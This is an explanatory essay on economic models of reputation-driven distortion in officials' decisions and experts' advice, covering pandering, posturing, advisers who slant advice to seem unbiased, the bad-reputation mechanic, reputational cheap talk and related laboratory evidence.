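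In the camera example, commentary can give the official a reason to pander. Suppose the challenger is 45 per cent likely to be an expert. Without commentary, the official wins whether or not she adopts the measure, so she follows her evidence. Now suppose a commentator judges her decision correctly 70 per cent of the time. If she adopts the measure and the commentator criticises her, voters still think she is 47 per cent likely to be an expert, and she wins. If she drops it and the commentator criticises her, their estimate falls to 38 per cent and she loses. When her evidence is against the measure, she has a 43 per cent chance of being criticised if she drops it, so she has a reason to adopt it anyway.

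Ashworth and Shotts also find that a "yes man" press, which criticises an official only when the evidence against her is overwhelming, can do better. Such criticism is rare, but it can help because it is reliable. Suppose the commentator never criticises a correct decision and exposes only one wrong decision in five. The official now has a 7 per cent chance of defeat if she drops the measure and a 13 per cent chance if she adopts it, so honesty is again the safer course.

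Voters also have to read the criticism. Devdariani and Hirsch (2022), in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability*, extend the 2001 model to voters who can learn the result of a policy only by making an effort. Such voters look for news that might change their vote, so they are most attentive in close races, and they follow some decisions more closely than others.

Voters intend to keep the front-runner, so only learning of a failure would change their minds. If officials are honest, a decision to drop the measure turns out wrong 18 per cent of the time and a decision to adopt it 9 per cent, so voters with limited patience will check only a decision to drop it, which is the unpopular choice. An official with a negative signal then faces a one-in-three chance of exposure if she drops the measure and none if she adopts it. She could safely drop it if checking were so hard that nobody did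 it, and she would have good reason to choose correctly if checking were so easy that voters examined both decisions. Making information somewhat easier to get can therefore hurt voters, and Devdariani and Hirsch offer this as a reason to be careful with subsidies for information about government performance.

Attention can help in a closer race. If voters are about to replace an official for dropping the measure, they look for a reason to change their minds and may catch her "in the act of being good". An honest decision then gives her a two in three chance of staying in office instead of none, which may be enough for an official who also cares about the policy to make it.

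Devdariani and Hirsch find that attention of this kind never produces fake leadership. Voters who intend to replace an official look into a decision when it is the popular one, because that is the one most likely to succeed. An official desperate for attention therefore does better to pander. This finding depends on voters directing their own attention. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025), in *The Political Economy of Attention*, distinguish goal-directed attention from attention captured by a striking event. If bold decisions attract coverage simply because they are bold, the imbalance that makes fake leadership worthwhile can return.

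Voters may also judge officials by how well off they feel, which depends partly on events outside officials' control. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, gives the example of Georgia in 2014, when the currency fell sharply against the dollar and voters with dollar debts blamed a government that could have done little about it. In Devdariani's model, the official foresees such a shock, but voters cannot separate its effects from those of her policy. She does not pander if the shock is very large, because it decides the election whatever she does, or if it is small, because voters can still judge the policy by its results. If the shock is medium-sized, she may pander as a last gamble when it is bad, or as insurance against having chosen wrongly when it is good. On balance, voters are worse off when officials can foresee the shocks.

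Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, study when an official acts rather than which policy she chooses. In their model, able politicians sometimes develop a good policy during a two-period term, and less able ones never do. Voters see whether and when the politician acts, but they can tell that a policy is good only if it succeeds before the election. A less able politician therefore imitates an able one who has been unlucky, and sometimes launches a policy she knows is bad.

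Suppose that an able politician has an even chance of developing a good policy in each period, and that a good policy has an even chance of visibly succeeding in each period after its launch. Suppose also that politicians gain only reputation from acting. By Gibbs and Shaver's reasoning, half of the less able politicians will launch a bad policy, and they will split evenly between early and late in the term. If half of all politicians are able, two thirds of early policies and half of late ones are good. If the chance of visible success rises to three quarters, only 27 per cent of less able politicians launch a bad policy, and two thirds of those wait until late in the term, when a bad policy is harder to tell from a good one that has not yet succeeded.

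### Rewarding the unexpected choice

Gersen and Stephenson illustrate posturing with a prime minister who must choose between a routine course and an extraordinary one, such as emergency price controls. Parliament thinks the routine course is 80 per cent likely to be right. Half of prime ministers are experts who can recognise an emergency. The others know no more than Parliament does, so they should always choose the routine course. If all prime ministers act honestly, the government is right 90 per cent of the time. But because only experts then take extraordinary action, taking it proves expertise, and choosing the routine course lowers the estimated chance that a prime minister is an expert from 50 to 44 per cent.

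Ordinary prime ministers who care enough about reputation will sometimes declare emergencies they have no evidence for. If reputation were all they cared about, they would declare emergencies 20 per cent of the time, as often as experts do, and the government would be right only 84 per cent of the time. Parliament would also learn nothing about which kind of leader it had.

Whether the audience rewards the expected choice or the unexpected one depends on which of them able officials choose relatively more often. Let π be the audience's confidence in the popular option and q the accuracy of an ordinary official's signal. Experts choose the unpopular option with probability 1 − π. If q is greater than π, honest ordinary officials follow their signals and choose the unpopular option more often than experts do, by

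(2π − 1) × (1 − q)

which is five percentage points in the camera case. Unpopular choices then look like mistakes, and officials pander. If q is less than π, honest ordinary officials always choose the popular option, so an unpopular choice looks like knowledge, and officials posture. With the same 60 per cent prior, an ordinary official whose signal is right 75 per cent of the time is tempted to pander, and one whose signal is right 55 per cent of the time is tempted to defy opinion.

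The second case requires officials to know something about their own ability, since they must know when their evidence is too weak to act on. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) finds that managers with no private information about their ability herd, while those with enough of it "anti-herd", departing from the expected choice more than they should. This suggests that a manager might conform early in her career and posture later, once she has learned how good she is.

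In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy studies decision-makers who can take advice. Those concerned with their reputation contradict both the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some decline to consult advisers even though the advice is free, presumably because an able person would need it less. Advisers respond by shading their reports, even if they care only about the outcome. In *Careerist judges*, Levy finds that judges similarly contradict earlier rulings too readily, because an appeal gives them a chance to show that they read the law correctly. Politicians can show off through how they act as well as what they do. In Judd's *Showing Off* (2017), an incumbent bypasses other institutions to display policymaking skill, even when acting alone produces worse policy.

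*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to seem a fast learner. At first she makes larger changes than her information justifies, but eventually she becomes too reluctant to change course when new evidence arrives.

Gersen and Stephenson give a numerical example of the second stage. An administrator must decide whether to privatise a service, when public provision is 60 per cent likely to be better. Experts always know which is better, while ordinary administrators receive two successive signals, each right 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary administrator whose first signal favours privatisation should privatise, since that is then 73 per cent likely to be right. If her second signal favours public provision, the two signals cancel out and she should reverse the decision. More than a third of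 ordinary administrators who privatise will receive this contrary signal. But experts never need to reverse, so reversing would reveal that she is not an expert. To avoid this, she may keep a policy that she thinks is 60 per cent likely to be wrong.

Experts may also dissent because they are compared with colleagues. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025) models a principal who judges experts against one another. An expert already thought to be much stronger than her rival may contradict both her own evidence and the rival's advice, because this makes the comparison less informative and protects her lead.

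Empirical evidence of anti-herding includes an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what respondents were told about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports a significant tendency to move away from the consensus. The survey is stronger evidence for the direction of the distortion than for its cause, because a firm answering a questionnaire has much less to gain from looking clever than a minister does.

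## Acting to look unbiased

An official may also distort her decisions to seem honest, even if nobody doubts her competence. She then has to avoid what a dishonest official would choose, even when it is the right thing to do.

Gersen and Stephenson illustrate this with a second version of the camera case. The official is now the US Secretary of Transportation, and the president, acting for the public, decides whether to keep her. There is a 50% chance that the cameras are worth their cost. The secretary knows for certain whether they are, but the president doesn't. The president also can't tell whether the secretary is public-spirited or captured, meaning she serves the car industry. The two are equally likely, and a captured secretary never requires the cameras.

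If public-spirited secretaries always did the right thing, the government would be right 75 per cent of the time, because captured secretaries would be right by accident half the time. But only a public-spirited secretary ever requires the cameras, so requiring them shows that she is public-spirited. Captured secretaries always decline and public-spirited ones decline half the time, so by Bayes' rule a secretary who declines has only a one in three chance of being public-spirited. A public-spirited secretary who cares enough about her job will therefore require the cameras even when she knows they are a waste of money. Once all public-spirited secretaries do this, the government is right only 50 per cent of the time.

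When officials wanted to seem expert, more pandering weakened the incentive to pander, but here it strengthens that incentive. If public-spirited secretaries always require the cameras, declining them proves capture. Suppose a public-spirited secretary values getting the decision right at 1, and values moving the president from certainty that she is captured to certainty that she isn't at 1.2. If the president expects honesty, she loses 0.8 in reputation by declining useless cameras, so she declines. If the president expects every public-spirited secretary to regulate, she loses 1.2 by declining, so she regulates.

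Gersen and Stephenson call this "populism" when officials fear seeming too friendly to an unpopular group, such as an industry lobby, and "political correctness" when they fear seeming hostile to a sympathetic one. If officials can also choose how harsh a policy is, public-spirited ones may make it harsher than anyone wants to set themselves apart from captured officials, who won't go that far. The same motive can affect which issues officials take up. Even if voters care most about the economy, attacking a disliked minority can be a quicker way for a politician to prove she is on their side.

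The secretary would have no reason to regulate against her own judgement if nobody could see her decision. Fox (2007) makes this argument about lawmakers in *Government transparency and policymaking*. His voter knows less than the lawmaker about which policy is best and worries that the lawmaker is an ideologue. When lawmakers expect their choices to be widely publicised, those who care enough about re-election pick the policy that makes them look unbiased over the one that is best for their constituents, including some who would have picked the best policy in private.

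Publicity might also push captured officials to regulate, which is good when regulation is right. Let p be the probability that the cameras are worth their cost. In private, public-spirited secretaries are always right and captured ones are right with probability 1 − p, so the average across the two types is 1 − p/2. If publicity makes everyone regulate, the decision is right with probability p. So publicity improves the decision only if p is above two thirds and captured officials care enough about their jobs to go along.

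### Advice that a prejudiced adviser would also give

Advisers face the same problem, and they cannot prove what they say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that an affirmative action programme is a bad way to tackle racism. She and the policy-maker she advises want the same things. But a racist would also advise against the programme, so her honest advice would make her seem more likely to be racist.

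In Morris's argument, the adviser cares only about getting good policy, now and later. She worries about her reputation because a policy-maker who suspects her of prejudice will discount her advice on the next question.

In a simple version of the model, the programme is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the adviser's private signal is right three times in four. The adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning she shares the policy-maker's aims, or biased, meaning she always wants the programme cut as far as possible. The policy-maker hears her advice, cuts the programme in proportion to the probability that it is harmful, and then learns whether it was harmful. They then repeat these steps once with a new question.

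Morris works backwards from the second question, when advisers have no reputation left to protect. A good adviser then tells the truth, and a biased one always says "harmful". If the policy-maker thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, hearing "harmful" raises his belief that the programme is harmful from 50 to 58 per cent. If he were sure she was good, it would rise to 75 per cent. Both kinds of adviser therefore want to have a good reputation before the second question.

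In the first round, a biased adviser must say "harmful" more often than a good one does. Otherwise saying it would not damage her reputation, and she would say it every time to get the policy she wants. So "harmful" always counts against the person who says it, and "good" always counts in her favour. If biased advisers always say "harmful" and good ones tell the truth, the policy-maker's belief that the adviser is good changes from 50 per cent to:

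| | The programme proves harmful | The programme proves good |
|---|---|---|
| She called it harmful | 43 per cent | 20 per cent |
| She called it good | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

An adviser gains reputation by calling the programme good and loses it by calling the programme harmful, whether or not she turns out to be right.

A good adviser whose evidence is against the programme must weigh a better decision now against more influence later. With these numbers, if biased advisers care equally about both questions, Morris's formulas imply that she will tell the truth unless the second question matters to her more than about twelve times as much as the first. Beyond that point she will at least sometimes call the programme good despite her evidence, and Morris proves that if the future matters enough, her advice on the first question carries no information.

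When good advisers want strongly enough to stand apart from biased ones, doing so becomes impossible, because lying does less harm as it becomes more common. If good advisers often say "good" to protect themselves, the policy-maker reacts less to the word, so a false "good" does less damage to policy. "Harmful" comes increasingly from biased advisers, so saying it damages an adviser's reputation more and persuades the policy-maker less. Eventually even a biased adviser has no reason to say it. The policy-maker then learns nothing about the programme or the adviser, and he ignores even an adviser who sincerely favours the programme.

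The harm in Morris's result is limited, because information disappears only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. The pressure on the adviser to look unbiased also doesn't tilt policy in one direction on average, since a rational policy-maker allows for it.

The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If people instead suspected the adviser of being an enemy who wanted the policy-maker to get everything wrong, a good adviser could tell the truth without hurting his reputation. Advisers who can prove what they saw or whose information is perfect can also stay honest, as can many who dislike lying. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, find that if the policy-maker is also unsure how well informed his adviser is, some informative advice always remains possible when advisers care a lot about reputation, presumably because being right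 then earns credit. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, even describe circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the politically incorrect side to improve their standing.

### The honest mechanic

In Morris's model, the policy-maker loses information but keeps his adviser. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) study clients who can leave, and find that an honest expert may lose all her business.

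The expert in the model is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the right repair as much as the motorist does, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Each motorist hires the mechanic at most once and can see his past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and one mechanic in twenty is a crook. If honest mechanics always make the right repair, she should hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he is a crook is at most two thirds. Honest mechanics replace the engine half the time and crooks always do, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook. The chance is 63 per cent after five replacements in a row and 77 per cent after six, so motorists would stop hiring him after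 the sixth.

Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced five engines in a row, and the next car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, nobody will hire him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he lets this customer down but proves that he isn't a crook, because crooks never do tune-ups. He does the tune-up if he cares enough about future business. A lecture formula in Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024) implies that he must value each job at more than three quarters of the one before it, assuming that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself.

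Motorists can foresee this. After five engine replacements, they expect even an honest mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs, which would be wrong half the time, so they don't hire him. He would therefore avoid a fifth replacement too, so motorists wouldn't hire him after four, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to his first customer. Nobody ever hires him, no matter how rare crooks are, although he could have worked honestly forever if there were none.

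Prat's remedy of judging an agent by results is not enough to solve the mechanic's problem. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, let motorists learn how earlier repairs turned out, and find that the problem remains unless this information is perfectly accurate. They also extend the example to other experts whom clients can choose not to consult, such as doctors and stockbrokers. The problem arises when every action that would make clients want to use the expert could also look like a sign of bad faith. Adding some mechanics who are honest regardless of the effect on their reputation doesn't help much. When both these mechanics and dishonest ones are rare, the honest ones must vastly outnumber the dishonest ones to change the outcome.

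Showing customers only the mechanic's recent jobs doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a later paper on the mechanic game, finds that a limited but long memory still ruins the mechanic. A short one avoids this only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

The collapse depends on customers thinking only about their own repair. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run aims. For example, a taxi company with a hundred cars might keep using a mechanic even after he replaced a suspicious number of engines in a row, because what it learned about him would be useful for later repairs.

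Real garages do find customers, but repeat business may not keep them honest. In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover researchers to garages with a test car. The researchers posed as either one-time visitors or potential regulars. Garages often did too much work or too little, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve their work. These results don't test Ely and Välimäki's explanation, however, since garages can also do poor work out of greed or incompetence.

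### Lies that reveal bias

In the second camera case, these distortions do at least help the audience find out who is biased. When all public-spirited secretaries require the cameras, the president can identify and replace every captured secretary.

Suppose the president can replace a secretary with a newcomer who has an even chance of being public-spirited, and the next secretary has no reputation to protect. The next secretary is then public-spirited 62.5 per cent of the time after honest behaviour and 75 per cent of the time after blanket regulation. Blanket regulation therefore makes each later decision about 6 percentage points more likely to be right, but the current one 25 points less likely. The public gains overall only if the next secretary makes more than four decisions of equal importance. If 80 per cent of secretaries are public-spirited, she would have to make more than ten,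 because the distortion spoils more good decisions and there are fewer captured officials to find. If captured secretaries regulate too, the president learns nothing.

Pavesi and Scotti examine the objection more generally, with a client who is unsure of both an adviser's ability and her integrity. If all advisers tell the truth, the client learns how able his adviser is but nothing about her bias, because biased and unbiased advisers behave alike. He may be better off if biased advisers sometimes push the option they favour, because they will then be wrong more often and he can drop them. This works best when he already has good reason to think that advisers are competent, though he makes some bad decisions in the meantime.

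Lies told by unbiased advisers are harder to defend than those told by the biased advisers in that case. Pavesi and Scotti find that if unbiased advisers misreport while biased ones tell the truth, the client never gets better at choosing whom to keep. An exception is when unbiased advisers never recommend what a biased one would profit from. For example, a patient might decide to leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that doctors are known to profit from. Unbiased doctors would then never recommend it, even to patients who need it, so any doctor who did would be revealed as biased. This can be better for a patient who expects much more serious illness later, but it doesn't help one who needs the treatment today.

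### Declaring interests

Disclosing interests might reduce these distortions, since they come from doubt about motives. If the president knew that the secretary had no ties to the car industry, the secretary could turn down useless cameras without suspicion. But a declaration of interests usually covers money, so it wouldn't help Morris's social scientist, who has no payment to declare and can't produce a document showing that she isn't a racist.

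Even when money is the issue, most earlier experiments found that disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest either didn't help the people taking the advice or harmed them. Researchers have suggested that this is because advisers may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned, and because listeners don't discount the advice enough.

Kartal and Tremewan (2018), in *An offer you can refuse*, point out that the adviser in nearly all those experiments could not avoid her conflict of interest. In their experiment, she knew which of two policies was right and could accept or refuse a payment that obliged her to recommend one of them. With compulsory disclosure, the decision-maker saw whether she had accepted. Decisions improved when the payment was for recommending the wrong policy, and were no worse when it was for recommending the right one. Evidence that voluntary disclosure helped was weaker.

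Some advisers turned down money that would not have changed their advice. When the policy the payment favored was the right one, many more advisers refused the payment under compulsory disclosure, so that the decision-maker would believe them. They too were acting to look unbiased, but this is much less harmful than the behavior Morris describes because the advice stays true.

The benefit weakened over the rounds of the experiment, and the payoffs may explain why. An adviser earned 6 if the decision-maker followed her recommendation, plus 5 for accepting payment to recommend the wrong policy or 1 for recommending the right one. An honest adviser therefore earned 7, while one who took the payment earned 11 if he followed her and 5 if he didn't. An adviser trying to maximize her earnings would refuse the payment only if more than two thirds of decision-makers rejected paid advice. Far fewer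 than half did, and many advisers learned this as they played.

Some medical journals do not rely on readers to be suspicious enough of writers with conflicts of interest. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has barred people with financial ties to a company from writing editorials about its products, and its editor said in 2000 that the journal did not consider disclosure enough.

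## Advisers who want to seem well informed

An adviser with no conflict of interest may still slant her advice to seem well informed. An analyst may have no shares in the company she covers, no fee that depends on her client's decision and no prejudice, but she knows the client will use her forecasts to judge how good her information is. Economists call this reputational cheap talk. The talk is "cheap" because any statement is equally easy to make, whatever she has seen, and "reputational" because she only wants people to think she is well informed.

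The standard economic model of advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, describes a partisan adviser who wants a particular decision, like a salesman who would like his customer to buy a little more than necessary. How much she can credibly say depends on how far her wishes differ from the listener's, and if they want the same thing she can tell the truth. A reputational adviser wants to seem well informed and doesn't care what the listener decides. The listener later learns what happened and can compare it with what she said, but *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this usually isn't enough to keep her honest.

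### Yes-or-no evidence

Later checking works best when the evidence can only be a yes or a no, like the official's in the camera case. Suppose a client asks an analyst whether a company's profits will rise. The analyst doesn't know her own ability, but on average her evidence is also right 75 per cent of the time. If the client believes the analyst is honest, the analyst wants only to be right.

Suppose her evidence points to a fall. If the client initially thought a rise was 60 per cent likely, her evidence outweighs his opinion, as the official's did, and she forecasts a fall. If he thought a rise was 80 per cent likely, a fall is still only 43 per cent likely, and she forecasts a rise. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that honesty is possible only if the client's initial opinion is no stronger than the evidence, which here means he thought a rise was between 25 and 75 per cent likely. Outside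 that range she would give the same forecast whatever she had seen, so the client learns nothing from it.

Her forecast of a rise is her best guess, but the client still loses useful information. If he invests only when the chance of a rise is above 70 per cent, he would want to know that her evidence has lowered it from 80 to 57.

### How strong the evidence is

Most evidence is neither conclusive nor worthless, so an adviser may need to say how confident she is. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study a simple model of such advice. Suppose profits are equally likely to rise or fall, and half of analysts are able while the rest receive noise that looks like evidence. Since an analyst doesn't know which kind she is, even the strongest evidence cannot make her more than 75 per cent sure which way profits will go.

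Take an analyst who is 70 per cent sure of a rise, with a client who believes whatever she says. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, his belief that she is able will move from 50 per cent to:

| Chance of a rise that she claims | Profits rise | Profits fall | What she can expect on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 67 per cent | 0 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 70 per cent (the truth) | 64 per cent | 17 per cent | 50 per cent |
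| 60 per cent | 58 per cent | 38 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

Able analysts seldom see strong evidence for something that then fails to happen. An analyst therefore loses 33 points of reputation when she is confident and wrong, but gains only 14 when she is confident and right. If she thinks an event is 70 per cent likely, she does better to say 60. If the client learns to read "60" as 70, she will switch to whatever number he reads as 60, so no scale of confidence can keep its meaning.

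Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that honest reporting almost always breaks down when evidence varies continuously. For an adviser to be honest, the truth must earn her a better expected reputation than any slightly different claim, whatever evidence she has. That happens only by coincidence, and a small change in the client's prior beliefs or in how the adviser values reputation would upset it. With yes-or-no evidence, her only alternative to the truth is its opposite, which is usually much worse for her.

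There are exceptions. If an analyst's profit figure is either exactly right or random, she should report it, because any other figure is almost certain to be wrong. She can also be honest if nobody has a prior expectation for her to lean towards. And a client who could write a contract might pay her enough for bolder reports to offset the risk to her reputation.

In the 50–50 example, the analyst can convey only the direction of her evidence. Suppose she tried to use two grades of optimism, "slightly likely" if she is between 50 and 62.5 per cent sure of a rise, and "very likely" if she is surer. An analyst exactly on the border would understate her evidence with the milder phrase and overstate it with the stronger one. She could expect a reputation of 51 per cent from the first and 47 from the second, so she would choose "slightly likely", and so would analysts who are a little more confident.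 The same reasoning applies wherever the border is, so it moves up until nobody says "very likely". The analyst is left with "rise" and "fall", and a client who hears "rise" puts its chance at 62.5 per cent, whether she was 51 or 75 per cent sure.

*Professional advice* begins with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than the size. On this theory, their predictions might be better on direction even if they had good evidence about size.

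Analysts can credibly tell a client which direction to expect only if he has almost no opinion of his own. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate that, in this example, analysts can convey no information once his prior for a rise is above 50.7 per cent or below 49.3. Even at 50.5 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which analysts forecast a rise only if they are at least 59 per cent sure of it. Forecasting a rise is then the bolder claim and hurts an analyst's reputation more if it is wrong, so analysts with weaker evidence are willing to forecast a fall. With a stronger prior, no threshold leaves analysts willing to make both forecasts. In this model, no analyst, whatever her reputation, can say anything credible to a client who is already more than two thirds sure. When advisers speak in turn, early advice can move the public's belief beyond the range in which later advisers can be credible,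 which is one explanation of herding.

These exact limits depend on the kind of evidence in the example. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a case in which an adviser can send three distinct messages, because less able advisers receive extreme signals more often, which makes a moderate claim look better. If evidence follows a bell curve, an adviser can always say whether hers is above or below what people expected. The more general finding is that some of the adviser's information is lost.

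The adviser gains nothing on average from shading her reports. A rational client expects the shading and allows for it, so the adviser's expected reputation is the same as if she had been honest. But the client decides with less information, and future employers learn less about her ability.

An adviser who knows how able she is also has a reason to exaggerate, like the officials who posture, because able advisers hold strong views more often. Her advice always conveys some information, however strong the prior belief, because the ablest advisers are confident enough to contradict that belief. When only the ablest dissent, dissent is such a good sign of ability that it protects their reputation even if they turn out to be wrong.

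### An experiment with coloured balls

Researchers can test the theory directly only if they know what an adviser privately believed, and they rarely do. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) solved this problem by supplying the advisers' evidence themselves in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan.

Each ball in the experiment had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. A "reporter" saw the shell of one ball and reported its colour to an "evaluator". The ball was equally likely to have come from an informative urn, in which shells and cores always matched, or an uninformative urn, in which the shell gave no information about the core's colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more the higher the estimate. The rules allowed reporters to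 call an orange shell blue, but not a blue shell orange.

Each urn held ten balls. In one version, six balls in each urn had blue cores, so the prior probability of blue was 6/10. The informative urn had four balls with orange shells, all with orange cores. The uninformative urn had five balls with orange shells, two with orange cores and three with blue. A reporter who saw an orange shell was equally likely to have any of these nine balls. Six of the nine had orange cores, so the probability of an orange core was 2/3.

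In the other version, eight balls in each urn had blue cores. The informative urn had two balls with orange shells, both with orange cores. The uninformative urn had five, one with an orange core and four with blue cores. A ball with an orange shell therefore had only a 3/7 probability of having an orange core.

If the evaluator expects honesty, he puts the chance that the urn is informative at two thirds when the report matches the core, and at zero when it doesn't. Under the 6/10 prior, a reporter with an orange shell can expect an estimate of 44 per cent (2/3 × 2/3) if she tells the truth and 22 per cent (1/3 × 2/3) if she says "blue". Under the 8/10 prior, she can expect 29 per cent if she tells the truth and 38 per cent if she says "blue". So honesty can be an equilibrium only under the 6/10 prior.

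Reporters chose in advance what they would say if they saw an orange shell. After some experience of the game, they chose to misreport it 51 per cent of the time under the 6/10 prior and 63 per cent under the 8/10 prior. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but about half of the plans were dishonest even when honesty was a possible equilibrium. Most experiments on partisan advice, by contrast, have found people more honest than theory predicts.

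The averages hide large differences between reporters. About 41 per cent misreported most of the time under both priors, and 30 per cent were mostly honest under both, even though lying paid better under the 8/10 prior. Only 15 per cent switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts.

One reason reporters were dishonest under the 6/10 prior is that honesty is more profitable than lying only if the evaluator expects it. If he thinks reporters always say "blue", he learns nothing from hearing it and his estimate stays at 50 per cent, which is better for the reporter than the 44 she can expect from an honest "orange". By Meloso and colleagues' formula, honesty is more profitable only if he thinks more than four in seven reporters are honest. Given what evaluators actually did, it was only slightly more profitable.

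Evaluators also misjudged when to trust reporters. Meloso and colleagues calculated from evaluators' estimates that the median evaluator believed 50 per cent of reporters were honest under the 6/10 prior, which was about right. Under the 8/10 prior, the median was 65 per cent, but only 37 per cent of reporters' plans were honest. When most cores are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is usually right, and evaluators seem to have mistaken this accuracy for honesty. They also treated errors as a sign of lying or poor information. After a "blue" report that proved wrong under the 8/10 prior, they put the chance that the urn was informative at 30 per cent on average, although reporters' actual behaviour justified 44 per cent.

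A learning model in which evaluators confuse accuracy with honesty fits these results. The experiment could not rule out that evaluators also wanted to punish people they suspected of lying. Whatever the cause, their harshness towards errors made lying less attractive under the 8/10 prior, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy for advisers.

Meloso and colleagues then replaced the human evaluators with computers. When the computer always treated reporters as honest, the share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points under the 6/10 prior, to about two thirds, and hardly changed under the 8/10 prior. When the computer started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved as they had with people. Their early reports mixed truth and lies, so the computer's estimate of their honesty never rose enough to make honesty clearly worthwhile.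 Meloso and colleagues advise firms to trust experts most on the questions about which the firms are most uncertain.

### Advice that prevents the check

In the experiment, the evaluator always saw the core. Outside the laboratory, an adviser can sometimes prevent anyone from finding out whether she was right. If an analyst advises against funding a start-up and the investor agrees, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded. A referee who persuades a journal to reject a paper may keep readers from ever judging its worth.

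*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models an audience that sees results more clearly when the advice has made it more optimistic. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 40 per cent chance of success and will fund it only if that rises to at least half. An analyst has favourable evidence, of a kind that is right 75 per cent of the time on average, so she thinks success is two thirds likely. If she recommends the start-up, investors fund it and she has a two in three chance of being proved right. If she advises against it, they don't fund it and never find out whether she was right. Provided they believe she is honest, they will think she is 82 per cent likely to be right, because her advice agrees with what they already suspected. An analyst who wants to seem well informed therefore advises against the start-up, even though she thinks it will probably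 succeed.

When the audience always sees the result, this analyst can be honest for any prior between 25 and 75 per cent. When negative advice keeps the audience from seeing the result, the range shrinks to between 50 and 75 per cent. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because experts cannot credibly recommend unknown products that people doubt. They show that the range widens again as later information about results improves.

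A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 40 per cent chance of success and will fund it if the chance is at least 25 per cent. If an analyst whose evidence is right 65 per cent of the time advises against it, their estimate falls only to 26 per cent. They fund it anyway and learn the result, so she may as well be honest. If her evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, the same advice lowers their estimate to 18 per cent. They don't invest, so they never learn whether the start-up would have succeeded. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, also find that experts with more reputation to lose tend to demand stronger evidence before recommending a risky option. In their model, a client can offset this by paying a bonus for success.

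A second analyst helps when one negative opinion would have been enough to stop the investment. The second may persuade investors to go ahead, so the first can't count on avoiding the check. But if it takes two negative opinions to stop the investment, adding a second analyst narrows the range of honest advice, because it makes it possible to avoid a check that would otherwise always have happened.

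### A judge who has to choose

Checking results afterwards can therefore keep an adviser honest about a yes-or-no question if her evidence outweighs what people already believe, they expect her to be honest, and the result will become known whatever she advises. It will rarely get her to say exactly how strong her evidence is. Competition doesn't change this in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, even if advisers want to look better than each other, as long as their errors are unrelated. But their finding doesn't cover contests in which the client picks whoever looks best.

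*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a contest of this kind and finds that it can keep an expert completely honest, even though nobody checks the result. A judge must choose between two speakers, who might be rival news outlets or two chatbots answering the same question. One is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. The speakers know which is which, but the judge doesn't. Each speaker wants only to be chosen.

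Suppose the truth is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the judge has a rough estimate that is never off by more than 0.3. She can reject any claim more than 0.3 from her estimate. An honest expert always passes this test. If the quack also passes, and spreads his claims as evenly as the truth, the judge has no reason to think either speaker is more likely to be the expert.

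If she chose by tossing a coin, the quack would always pander by making moderate claims instead of spreading his claims evenly, because a claim near the middle of the scale passes her test 30 per cent of the time and a claim at either end only 15 per cent. But when both speakers' claims pass, she loses nothing by favouring the more extreme one, since the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert. By Hörner and Onuchic's formula, she should favour extreme claims just enough that a claim at the end of the scale wins 90 per cent of the time when it passes, and one in the middle 45 per cent. The quack then has a 13.5 per cent chance of winning with either, so he gains nothing by making moderate claims.

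The expert is honest because a lie might fail the test, which the truth always passes. The judge picks the expert 86.5 per cent of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the two speakers would serve her better. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, by contrast, two equally credible advisers must have equal reputations, so the client cannot reward the bolder one.

This is the best equilibrium for the judge, but there are others, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and she chooses at random. The quack may go back to making moderate claims if the truth is usually moderate, or if the judge already thinks he is more likely to be the expert. The expert stays honest in both cases.

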